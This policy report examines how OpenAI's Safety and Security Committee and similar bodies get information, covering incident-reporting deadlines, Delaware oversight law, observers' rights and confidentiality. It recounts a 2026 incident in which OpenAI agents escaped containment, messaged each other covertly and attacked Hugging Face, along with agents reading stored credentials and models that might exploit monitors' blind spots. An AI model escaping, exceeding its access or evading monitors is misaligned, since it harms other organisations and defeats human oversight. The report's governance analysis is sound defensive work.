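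If employees think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled, they can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal to the SSC would be more useful, because senior leaders may have approved the decision not to disclose or may be embarrassed by the incident.

### Deadlines for telling regulators

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to governments. California's SB-53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

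In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's Code of Practice also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

These laws cover fewer incidents than a committee should hear about. Under SB-53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so whether SB-53 covers it depends mostly on how one reads the part about deception. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI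 asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

Directors may not know about an incident even when their company reports it on time, because a compliance lawyer can file the report without showing it to anyone on the board. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki but would not say when. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the SSC had received the same information. A committee can easily make sure it is informed by requiring a copy of every incident report on the day it goes to a regulator.

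SB-53 requires employees' concerns to reach the board in one case. Large developers must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about catastrophic risks, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the employee accuses. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns encourages staff to report serious safety risks and allows anonymous reports. Quarterly sharing is far too slow for responding to an attack that lasts a weekend, but it could show directors a pattern that managers have stopped noticing.

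### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is the best test of these ideas, because investigators and critics have worked out many of the dates. The table mainly combines accounts by Not For Private Gain and Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who wrote to Altman in September to demand more information.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised board | A team at OpenAI noticed during May but did not understand the significance |
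| 26 May | Agents first got past the boundary that should have kept them off the internet | Unclear |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity | Responders, who linked it to an evaluation and advised that stopping "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Agents crashed an internal server, and security systems flagged suspicious activity again | Staff who handled the crash and the alert |
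| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | Staff who ran them |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, without knowing about OpenAI's role |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind it | OpenAI's investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | Everyone |

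Casar criticises OpenAI for letting evaluations continue after both alerts. This criticism is strongest for 7 July, when the company deliberately resumed them after two alerts and a server crash within ten days. The signs in May were harder to interpret, since the people who noticed the messages had no reason to expect an attack on another company two months later.

Staff may also have become used to such incidents. A letter to OpenAI from US senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that the attack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. People who see minor escapes every few weeks will reasonably stop treating each one as an emergency. A written rule is useful because it applies even when nobody is surprised.

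#### What is known of the SSC's part

Public evidence does not show whether the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain say they do not know whether the committee played any role in the events, or whether anyone told it about the earlier failures to contain agents. They want OpenAI to disclose how it kept the SSC informed and what the committee did in response. After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation.

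Overseeing the investigation is the right job for the SSC, but an awkward one if the committee had received warnings. An investigation into who knew what should also cover the directors, and the SSC can't credibly oversee that part. If the committee had received no warnings, the investigation should explain why. Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model in internal use had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI had not answered by early September. The SSC should have asked how many such events there had been and how many OpenAI had disclosed to the committee.

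### Three rules applied to the dates

The three made-up rules below differ mainly in when their time limits start. We assume that the responders on 27 June did not grade the activity as serious, which fits their advice that stopping was unnecessary. We also assume that the investigation ended on 26 August, when OpenAI and METR, an independent research organisation, published their findings.

| Rule | Clock starts | Latest date for notice to the committee | Compared with the attack |
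|---|---|---|---|
| Report suspicious activity by a model within 24 hours of the alert | 27 June | 28 June | 13 days before it began |
| Report a serious incident within 72 hours of grading it | 20 July | 23 July | 10 days after it ended |
| Report findings within five days of finishing the investigation | 26 August | 31 August | 49 days after it ended |

Under the 72-hour rule, the SSC could have learned of the incident two days after the public did. The rule is less strict than it looks, because the 72 hours would not have started until someone recognised the problem. The investigation rule would have been useless for preventing the attack, but it might still produce the best report, which is a good reason to require an early notice followed by findings.

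OpenAI's disclosure targets would not have worked much better as a rule for the committee. Counted from the alert on Saturday 27 June, six business days would have ended on 7 July, the day the evaluations resumed, and twelve would have ended on 15 July, after the attack. Both dates allow for the Independence Day holiday on Friday 3 July. Because the agents attacked over a weekend, a committee's deadlines should be set in hours, and its chair needs a deputy who can be reached at weekends.

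If staff had also been required to tell the chair before restarting anything involved in an incident, the SSC would have heard by 7 July, four days before the attack began. Restarts are rarer than alerts, so this rule would add very little work.

An early notice might not have changed anything. On 28 June it would probably have said that security systems had flagged suspicious activity, that responders had linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and that they saw no need to stop. A part-time director could easily have accepted this, though a better-informed one might have asked whether the agents could reach the internet and whether anyone was monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI was not monitoring their reasoning, and that alone should have been enough to pause the evaluations.

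Early notices also create more work for the chair. California says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these had all happened within six months, the chair would have received about three notices a week, plus an unknown number of false alarms. A chair with some staff could manage that, and the other members could see the totals on the dashboard and read only the serious cases. A chair without staff would probably start skimming, so the committee should then narrow the definition, for example to activity that may have reached another organisation's systems or disabled a safeguard, but still count the deadline from the alert.

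### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing created a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of any profits from that conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

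The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The difference matters to a committee because a rule requiring staff to report such signs to directors could have helped if staff ignored them, but if staff missed them, the company needed better monitoring first. The known dates suggest some of both, since responders saw the alert of 27 June but apparently did not realise what it meant.

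The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that is one of the defendants. The opening of the complaint groups the Foundation and OpenAI Group together as "OpenAI", so its statements about what OpenAI knew do not distinguish what directors knew from what engineers knew. None of the allegations in the press accounts cited here concerns what anyone told the directors or the SSC. The fact that the Foundation is being sued is therefore not evidence that its directors had received warnings.

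The figure of more than 80 losses of control is more informative. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), it is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and the state says the company provided little other information. IBTimes UK notes that these are OpenAI's own reports and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But if OpenAI could give the number to the Attorney General, it could also have given it to the SSC. It is still unknown whether it did so, and when.

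California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would weaken any escalation rule, because many incidents come to light only when an employee chooses to mention them. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiries. According to a passage of the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

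In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework, and said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He has a point about other labs, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. But the measures he listed all came after the attack, so they do not address the allegation that OpenAI should have foreseen it. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

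### What Delaware law requires of boards

OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation are both Delaware corporations. In the 1996 *Caremark* decision, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them important information about legal compliance. Stockholders who sued on this basis almost always lost until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019.

That case was about Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report food safety problems to it, and no regular time for discussing them. Managers had received several reports of contamination in the years before the outbreak.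 The directors had heard some good news about food safety, but the board's minutes contained no sign that they had heard about these reports.

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed government rules, that inspectors visited its plants and that managers had safety manuals. The Delaware Supreme Court did not think this was enough and let the case go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and none of these measures gave the board its own way of learning about problems. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that reported every incident to California on time but had no system for telling its directors.

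The Court of Chancery reached a similar result about Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had several committees, but none was responsible for aircraft safety. Neither the managers' safety review process nor the employee complaint process had a regular link to the board. The directors heard about safety mainly when management chose to raise it.

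After the first crash, management gave the directors no information for a week. Their first conference call about it came more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. The judge allowed the stockholders to argue both that the board had no proper reporting system and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

On paper, OpenAI is in a better position than either company because it has a committee, the SSC, devoted entirely to safety and security. But the reporting line in OpenAI's published description of its incident plan ends with "appropriate internal teams", much as Boeing's safety process ended with managers. This similarity disappears if the SSC has a written right to prompt notice of incidents.

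#### How high the bar is

Directors are liable under these cases only if they acted in bad faith, not if they were merely careless. Stockholders have to show that the board made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that it had one and consciously ignored what it learned. Neither Blue Bell nor Boeing went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The judges ruled only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach of duty.

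A case about the software company SolarWinds shows how little a board can do and still escape liability. In December 2020, the company discovered that hackers had put malicious code into its software and used it to get into government agencies and businesses. Stockholders alleged that the board, which had assigned cybersecurity to a committee, had not discussed the subject for 26 months. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because the committee existed, and its poor oversight was not bad faith. An AI developer with a safety committee and a few briefings a year would probably escape liability too, even if the committee learned of a serious incident from the news.

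Who can sue also matters. The SSC's members sit on the board of a nonprofit that has no stockholders, so an attorney general would most likely have to bring any claim against them. Stockholders of OpenAI Group could sue that company's directors, most of whom also sit on the nonprofit's board.

A director who receives a clear warning and does nothing faces more legal risk than one who never received it, so a cautious lawyer might prefer fewer written notices. *Marchand* and the Boeing decision limit this strategy, because having no reporting system at all is also a breach. In both cases, stockholders used their right to inspect company records to get the minutes, and the judges drew conclusions from what the minutes left out. Since 2023, Delaware courts have also held that officers, not only directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upward. A manager who withholds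 an alert from the SSC to protect its members could therefore face legal trouble too, although stockholders would again have to prove bad faith.

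## Who is entitled to information, and the means to use it

A committee member who thinks something is missing from the papers can ask for it, but whether the company has to provide it depends mostly on the member's legal position. The law gives company directors broad rights to information. Board observers and trustees have only the rights in their agreements, and advisers get whatever the company chooses to share.

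### What a director can demand

Delaware law determines what the directors of OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic can see. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". Travis Laster is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes of this kind. He reasoned that directors need information to fulfil their duty to protect the company. A company must therefore give each director whatever it gives the others, including legal advice.

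When Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, asked about a possible deal, the company told him that nothing was in the works. On 29 March 2013 it emailed him eleven documents totaling 385 pages and called a board meeting for the next afternoon to approve a major refinancing. Another 77 pages arrived later that day. The other directors approved the deal over his objection, and the company then tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him. Laster ruled that it could not withhold advice given before the meeting.

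A Delaware company can limit a director's access to legal advice in three ways. It can agree on limits in advance, openly set up a committee that excludes the director and hires its own lawyers, or withhold advice once the company and the director are so clearly in conflict that he can't expect the board's lawyers to act for him. *Information Rights of Conflicted Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) lists the same three limits in its account of another ruling, so the law seems fairly settled. Fear that a director will leak something is not enough to justify withholding advice, although concrete evidence might be. In a 2020 case about WeWork, Bouchard, then chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, said that managers cannot cut off a director's access on their own.

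None of these limits covers an ordinary test report, because it is not legal advice. If management refused to show a director of OpenAI Group the full results for a new model, she could sue and would probably win. But few directors would sue their own company, and the model might be launched before a judge heard the case. The right is useful mainly because management knows it would probably lose such a lawsuit.

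A director who loses her seat also loses the right to new information. Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, described how Ira Weiss, a director who opposed the sale of his company, formally requested documents about the sale on 7 December 2021. Stockholders removed him the next day, and the company told him that his request was "no longer relevant". At OpenAI Group, the Foundation's board appoints the directors and can remove them, so the chief executive could not remove a director alone.

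| Position | Source of the right | Can this person demand a test report that management has not circulated? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Delaware law | Yes, with narrow exceptions | SSC members who also sit on the board of OpenAI Group |
| Board observer | Agreement with the company | Only if the agreement provides for it | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano at OpenAI Group |
| Trustee | The trust's documents | Only if those documents provide for it | Members of Anthropic's LTBT |
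| Adviser | A contract, if there is one | Usually not | The security experts OpenAI retained in 2024 |

### Directors and observers on OpenAI's SSC

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, but the models, the test results and the safety researchers are at OpenAI Group. All SSC members are directors of the Foundation, so they can see its records. The Foundation's nonprofit status probably makes no difference, since in 1987 a Delaware court applied the rule on legal advice to a corporation without stockholders. But those records won't include a report that OpenAI Group never sent to the Foundation.

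Most of the Foundation's directors avoid this problem by sitting on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI on its restructuring agreements, lists Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Christiano as the only exceptions among the 11 directors. Both rely on the terms for board observers to learn what the commercial board knows.

Kolter's basic rights of access are public. Under the memorandum the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, he can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, plus any additional information it shares with the board about AI safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same rights in almost the same words.

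These terms are generous for an observer, but they cover only what reaches the board of OpenAI Group. If management keeps a report from that board, a director could demand it, but Kolter, as an observer, has no right to it. A smaller gap appears if the board receives a one-off paper about a customer contract that commits OpenAI to delivering a new model by a certain date. The company does not share such papers regularly, and management could argue that this one is about sales, but the SSC would want to know about the deadline before reviewing the model.

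The terms of Christiano's appointment are not public. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment in September 2026, it called him a "non-voting observer" on the board of OpenAI Group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director, but the Foundation's description is more reliable. The memorandum gives observer rights only to the SSC's chair, so Christiano's rights must come from another source and could be narrower.

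Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The Foundation states that in this role he will "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal covers his government work, so it doesn't stop him from taking part in the SSC's decisions. But the SSC can't expect him to report what CAISI finds in OpenAI's models or anyone else's, and will have to get those results from OpenAI or from CAISI itself.

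This structure gives the strongest information rights to the SSC members with the most divided duties, those who sit on both boards and so also serve a company with investors. The two members who don't sit on both boards have weaker rights. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, which reduces this conflict. It would still be better if the most independent members had the most access to information.

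The members who sit on both boards could perhaps pass papers to the other two. In the *Hyde Park* decision, Laster pointed out that a person with two roles "has only one brain" and will use the same knowledge in both. When a director represents an investor, Delaware law therefore presumes that the director may share information with that investor, unless a contract changes this. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so it has a good argument that the same rule applies. No court seems to have ruled on this for a structure like OpenAI's. The company could remove the doubt by agreeing that any SSC member may request whatever a director of OpenAI Group could request.

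#### The approval right

The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security. The SSC can require stronger safeguards or stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The approval right probably gets the committee more information than the observer terms do, because members can refuse to approve a release until they have read a particular report. Kolter's testimony that requests for data have delayed launches is consistent with this.

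Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the approval right extends. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". The right surely covers the release of a model, but it is less clear whether it would have covered the decision to restart cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. The right also does little to uncover problems the committee has never heard of, since members must know about a decision before they can hold it up.

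OpenAI must give the contract to California's Attorney General, who can then check what it contains. But even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to get information from a company, as the Attorney General's Office says it did after the Hugging Face attack. If that account is true, the SSC has one advantage over the state, because OpenAI needs the committee's approval to release its next model.

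### What Anthropic's trustees can ask for

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are not directors, so they do not have a director's rights. They depend on the trust agreement and on company policies in which Anthropic promises them certain safety documents. Anthropic has described the trust in general terms but does not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees could demand a test report, interview staff or hire experts at the company's expense. A promise in a policy is also weaker than a right in an agreement if the company can change the policy on its own.

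The trustees can ask the Responsible Scaling Officer, the senior executive responsible for risk at Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for documenting such a role, while the median developer scored zero. However, the officer works for the company whose decisions the trustees want to check.

The directors the trust elects may be a better source because they have full rights under Delaware law, but it is unclear whether they can tell the trustees what they learn. The trust would have a reasonable claim under the *Hyde Park* rule if these directors represent it, much as Weiss represented his venture capital firm. Anthropic might instead take the view that they have no special relationship with the trust once elected. A confidentiality agreement could settle the matter either way. If the directors can't speak frankly, the trustees have to decide whether to keep them without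 knowing much about how well they oversee safety.

### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires more than a right to receive papers. A developer must give responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks to a committee of its board or another suitable independent body. It must also give that body appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, directors could not have someone rerun a test for them.

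The Code leaves companies a lot of room to decide what is appropriate. OpenAI could also give the resources to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks under EU law, rather than to the SSC. The SSC should ask for the same resources, since it is the committee that can stop a release.

### Time, staff and lawyers

The SSC's members are part-time. If five members each spent ten hours a month on the committee, they would work 50 hours in total. The roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI would work about 32,000 hours in the same month. Three full-time staff would add 480 hours, almost ten times the members' total, and could read the full reports behind the summaries, keep track of unanswered questions and check some of the figures before each meeting.

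The SSC may have no such staff. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to supporting its oversight of the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Three of the report's writers work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and two for Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. They want the nonprofit to have more control over the company, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses. Still, their finding is carefully worded. OpenAI could easily rebut it by describing the staff it provides, but does not appear to have replied.

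A lack of public evidence is fairly weak evidence here, since the Foundation has no particular reason to announce hiring an analyst. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave somewhat stronger evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". But the question was about research staff, and the SSC might get its support from OpenAI Group's employees.

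Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to employees, models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement that puts this into practice is not public, and OpenAI Group can't end it without the Foundation's written consent.

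This is a strong right, but it belongs to the nonprofit as a whole. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it claims that the Foundation is required to staff the SSC properly, because no clause mentions staff for the SSC. If Kolter wanted five analysts and the company offered one, the Foundation's board would have to settle the dispute. By the website's count, nine of that board's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to provide the analysts.

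Borrowed employees would be much better than nothing, but they eventually go back to their old jobs. An analyst on loan from a safety team might hesitate to criticise the manager who will write her next performance review. The SSC should therefore have at least a few staff of its own, hired and paid by the Foundation. The Foundation can afford this. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten staff at a very generous $1 million each would cost 1% of that.

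The SSC also needs its own lawyer, because OpenAI Group's lawyers are badly placed to advise it on whether OpenAI Group must hand over a document. Under the *Kalisman* decision, a properly formed committee can hire separate lawyers and keep their advice confidential from excluded directors. It is not publicly known whether the SSC, or even the nonprofit's board, has done so. The memorandum lets California's Attorney General hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major corporate changes, but it has no matching clause for the SSC.

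US law is much clearer about committees that oversee accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them. The committee must also set up a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares by 2027. Its audit committee would then have these rights by law, while its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is responsible for catastrophic risks, would still depend on private agreements. OpenAI could fix this by giving the SSC the same rights.

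OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be a good place to describe the SSC's resources and access. The memorandum sets no date but requires one at least once a year, which suggests a deadline around the end of October 2026. No report appears to have come out by late November. Not For Private Gain want the report to give specific numbers for the committee's funding and personnel, and to describe its access to OpenAI's technology.

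Christiano's appointment is the clearest improvement since their report. It met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline and gave the committee another expert, but a part-time expert does not replace a staff.

### Talking to safety researchers

Researchers often know about a problem before it appears in any report, so a committee should be able to talk to them directly. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had all worked on safety, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a third advisory body. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models possible to monitor, and they say he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives. If their account is right, at least one researcher has had direct contact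 with directors, though they do not say whether these directors were on the SSC.

The three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns. The company said in the statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they described in their letter. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

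Most of the conduct that the researchers defend involved contact with outside organisations or accidental access to an executive's email, so the case does not show that talking to the SSC is risky. But they also mention rumours about a "board-level memo", and say that nobody at OpenAI had raised the memo with them. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three researchers, employees who hear such rumours may become more cautious, and those who are unsure what is allowed will probably not email a director.

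The position is especially unclear for Kolter and Christiano because neither is a director of OpenAI Group. Sending a worrying test result to a director looks like an internal matter, but a nervous employee could reasonably wonder whether sending it to either man would count as disclosure outside the company. OpenAI should have a written rule that any employee may take a safety concern to any SSC member, with supporting documents and without a manager's permission. The company has published protocols for outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on their discussions with employees. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything similar for its own safety committee.

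SB-53 requires developers to share anonymous reports with their directors, but if the developer is OpenAI Group, the law does not require the company to send them to Kolter or Christiano. Kolter should receive them anyway under the memorandum, because they are safety information that goes to the board. Christiano's access depends on his unpublished terms, so it would be simpler to send the reports to the whole SSC.

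The EU's Code also suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The SSC should ask for one, run by someone outside management. It would show whether the fear the three researchers describe is widespread, though not whether the October dismissals were fair.

### Whether more access weakens independence

Some people would object that this access could turn directors into managers. A director who comments on draft tests and suggests safeguards will later have to judge work that is partly their own, much as the managers on the first version of the SSC did. Managers might also start waiting for a director's opinion before deciding anything, which would make it harder to tell who was responsible. Christiano's expertise adds to the risk because researchers will want his advice.

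Preserving directors' independence is a good reason for them not to give instructions, but a weak reason to stop them from reading documents and asking questions. A director who reads the raw results of a test has not helped to design it. Audit committees have had their own advisers and a channel for complaints for more than two decades without running the accounting department. A director who sees only management's summary isn't very independent either, because she has little basis for disagreeing with it.

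A reasonable rule would let SSC members read any document, question anyone and request new tests, but would not let them tell staff how to build or fix a safeguard. If Christiano did help design one, another member should lead its review. Requests should go through the chair or the committee's staff, who could remove duplicates and answer some questions from existing records. Otherwise, five directors making separate requests could easily take up time that the safety teams need for testing.

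The objection applies most strongly to constant involvement, such as attending the safety teams' daily meetings, because people who have watched a decision develop step by step tend to find the result reasonable. One or two members could stay close to the research while the others keep more distance, so that someone on the SSC reads each release packet without having followed the model's development.

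## What commercial and security confidentiality withholds

Even a committee with good lawyers and its own staff will sometimes be told that a document is too sensitive to share. Some refusals are reasonable. A director doesn't need to know how to make a nerve agent to decide whether the company should sell a model that could explain it. But the people who decide what is too sensitive usually work for the company the committee oversees.

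The table lists the usual grounds for secrecy. The last three columns are judgements about when each ground justifies withholding details, assuming the readers have promised confidentiality.

| Ground | What it covers | Whom it binds | Against a board committee? | Against a trust? | Against an outside panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Techniques and data that competitors don't know about | Staff, directors and anyone who has signed an agreement | No, unless a member works for a competitor | Only the method, not its effect on safety | Usually, unless the panel has to assess the method |
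| Unreleased products | Plans, prices and launch dates | The same people | No | Not for a model awaiting release | Sometimes |
| Partners' and customers' contracts | Terms the company has promised to keep secret | The company | Rarely | Depends on the contract | Usually |
| Legal privilege | Confidential legal advice | The company, which can lose the protection by sharing | Rarely | Often for advice, never for facts | The same |
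| Securities rules | Publicity before a share offering; trading on inside information | The company, and anyone who might trade | No | No | No |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Everyone with access | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for supervised testing |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Everyone who knows of them | Only the instructions for using them | The same | Not if the panel has to assess the fix |
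| Biological and chemical details | Steps that would help someone make a weapon | Everyone with access | Only the steps | Only the steps | Not for specialists who have to assess them |
| Classified findings | Results the government has classified | Everyone with access, by law | Yes, for members without clearance | The same | The same |

### Commercial grounds

US law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can share the secret with a director without losing this protection, because directors already have a duty of confidentiality. The owner can also share it with a trustee or adviser who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

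The SSC rarely needs to know exactly how OpenAI trains a model, but it does need to know whether a method makes the model harder to oversee. *Not For Private Gain* mentions a rumour that GPT-6 Astra uses a new technique that makes it smarter and more cost-efficient but harder to monitor. The rumour may be wrong, but if it is right, OpenAI could keep the technique secret and still tell directors how much harder the model is to monitor.

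Plans for unreleased models are even harder to withhold from the SSC, since its job is to review those models. The company has more reason to withhold them from an outside adviser, such as a security consultant, who may also work for a competitor. It can often describe the problem to the adviser without giving the model's name or launch date.

Contracts with partners and customers usually let each company share the terms with its own directors, officers and professional advisers. Trustees are none of these, and the wording may not clearly cover Kolter and Christiano, who are directors only of the nonprofit. OpenAI and Anthropic could solve this by naming their oversight bodies in future contracts. The terms can matter a great deal for safety. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, could affect which safeguards a model runs with, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to reveal whether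 the SSC reviewed it.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company can lose it by sharing the advice with outsiders, and a court might treat a trustee, an adviser or even a board observer as an outsider. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so emailing a failed safety test result to the legal department does not make the result privileged.

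Sending a report through lawyers may not protect it from disclosure. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had a security firm investigate under the direction of the bank's outside lawyers, then claimed that the firm's report was legally protected. A federal court ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. OpenAI may be tempted to involve lawyers in more incident reports now that California is suing it. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should insist on a separate factual account of each incident.

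OpenAI's reported plan to list its shares adds another possible ground for withholding information. Before an offering, US law restricts public statements that could stir up interest in the shares, but it does not restrict what a company tells its own directors. Committee members who learn important unpublished information must not trade on it, but that is a poor reason to keep them uninformed when the company can ban them from trading. A listing would give OpenAI Group's directors a stronger reason to ask for documents. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue directors over a serious misstatement in the offering documents. A director's main defence is that she made a reasonable investigation, which would be hard to show if she had never read the incident reports.

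### Security grounds

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Keeping the weights secret doesn't hinder the SSC's work, because no committee member needs a copy. But the SSC does need to know how well the company protects the weights.

Unpatched vulnerabilities include flaws that a model like Astra finds in other companies' software. The developer should tell the software's maker and keep the details confidential while the maker fixes the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days for this. Directors can do their job knowing only the number and severity of these flaws and whether the makers know about them. The SSC needs more detail about weaknesses in the developer's own safeguards, because it has to decide whether to allow a launch despite them. A refusal to share details of either kind of vulnerability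 should have an end date, because the reason for secrecy mostly disappears once a fix is in place.

A newer problem is that the company's own models might read the papers. Charnock and colleagues note that misaligned models, like human attackers, could use information about safeguards to get around them. This is a realistic concern at OpenAI, where agents have read hundreds of the company's stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain. A list of a monitor's blind spots should therefore be kept on paper or on a system that the monitored models can't reach.

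Directors need to know whether the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and how much. Specialists who have read the model's answers can tell them. The paper can omit the dangerous steps, but it should include any disagreement between the specialists.

#### Classified government tests

Classification is the strictest ground for withholding information because neither the company nor the committee can waive it. US rules for companies that hold classified material let a board exclude directors who lack security clearance from access to it. It is not public whether OpenAI has done this. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who was on the SSC in 2024, might get access more easily than the other members, but he could tell them only what the government permitted.

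This has mattered more since the US government began reviewing models before release. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for these reviews, and on 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the government classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself was unclassified, but the government did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

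Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House's framework for testing AI models published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It does not appear to have done so since. A late-October summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), covers the June order but mentions no published text.

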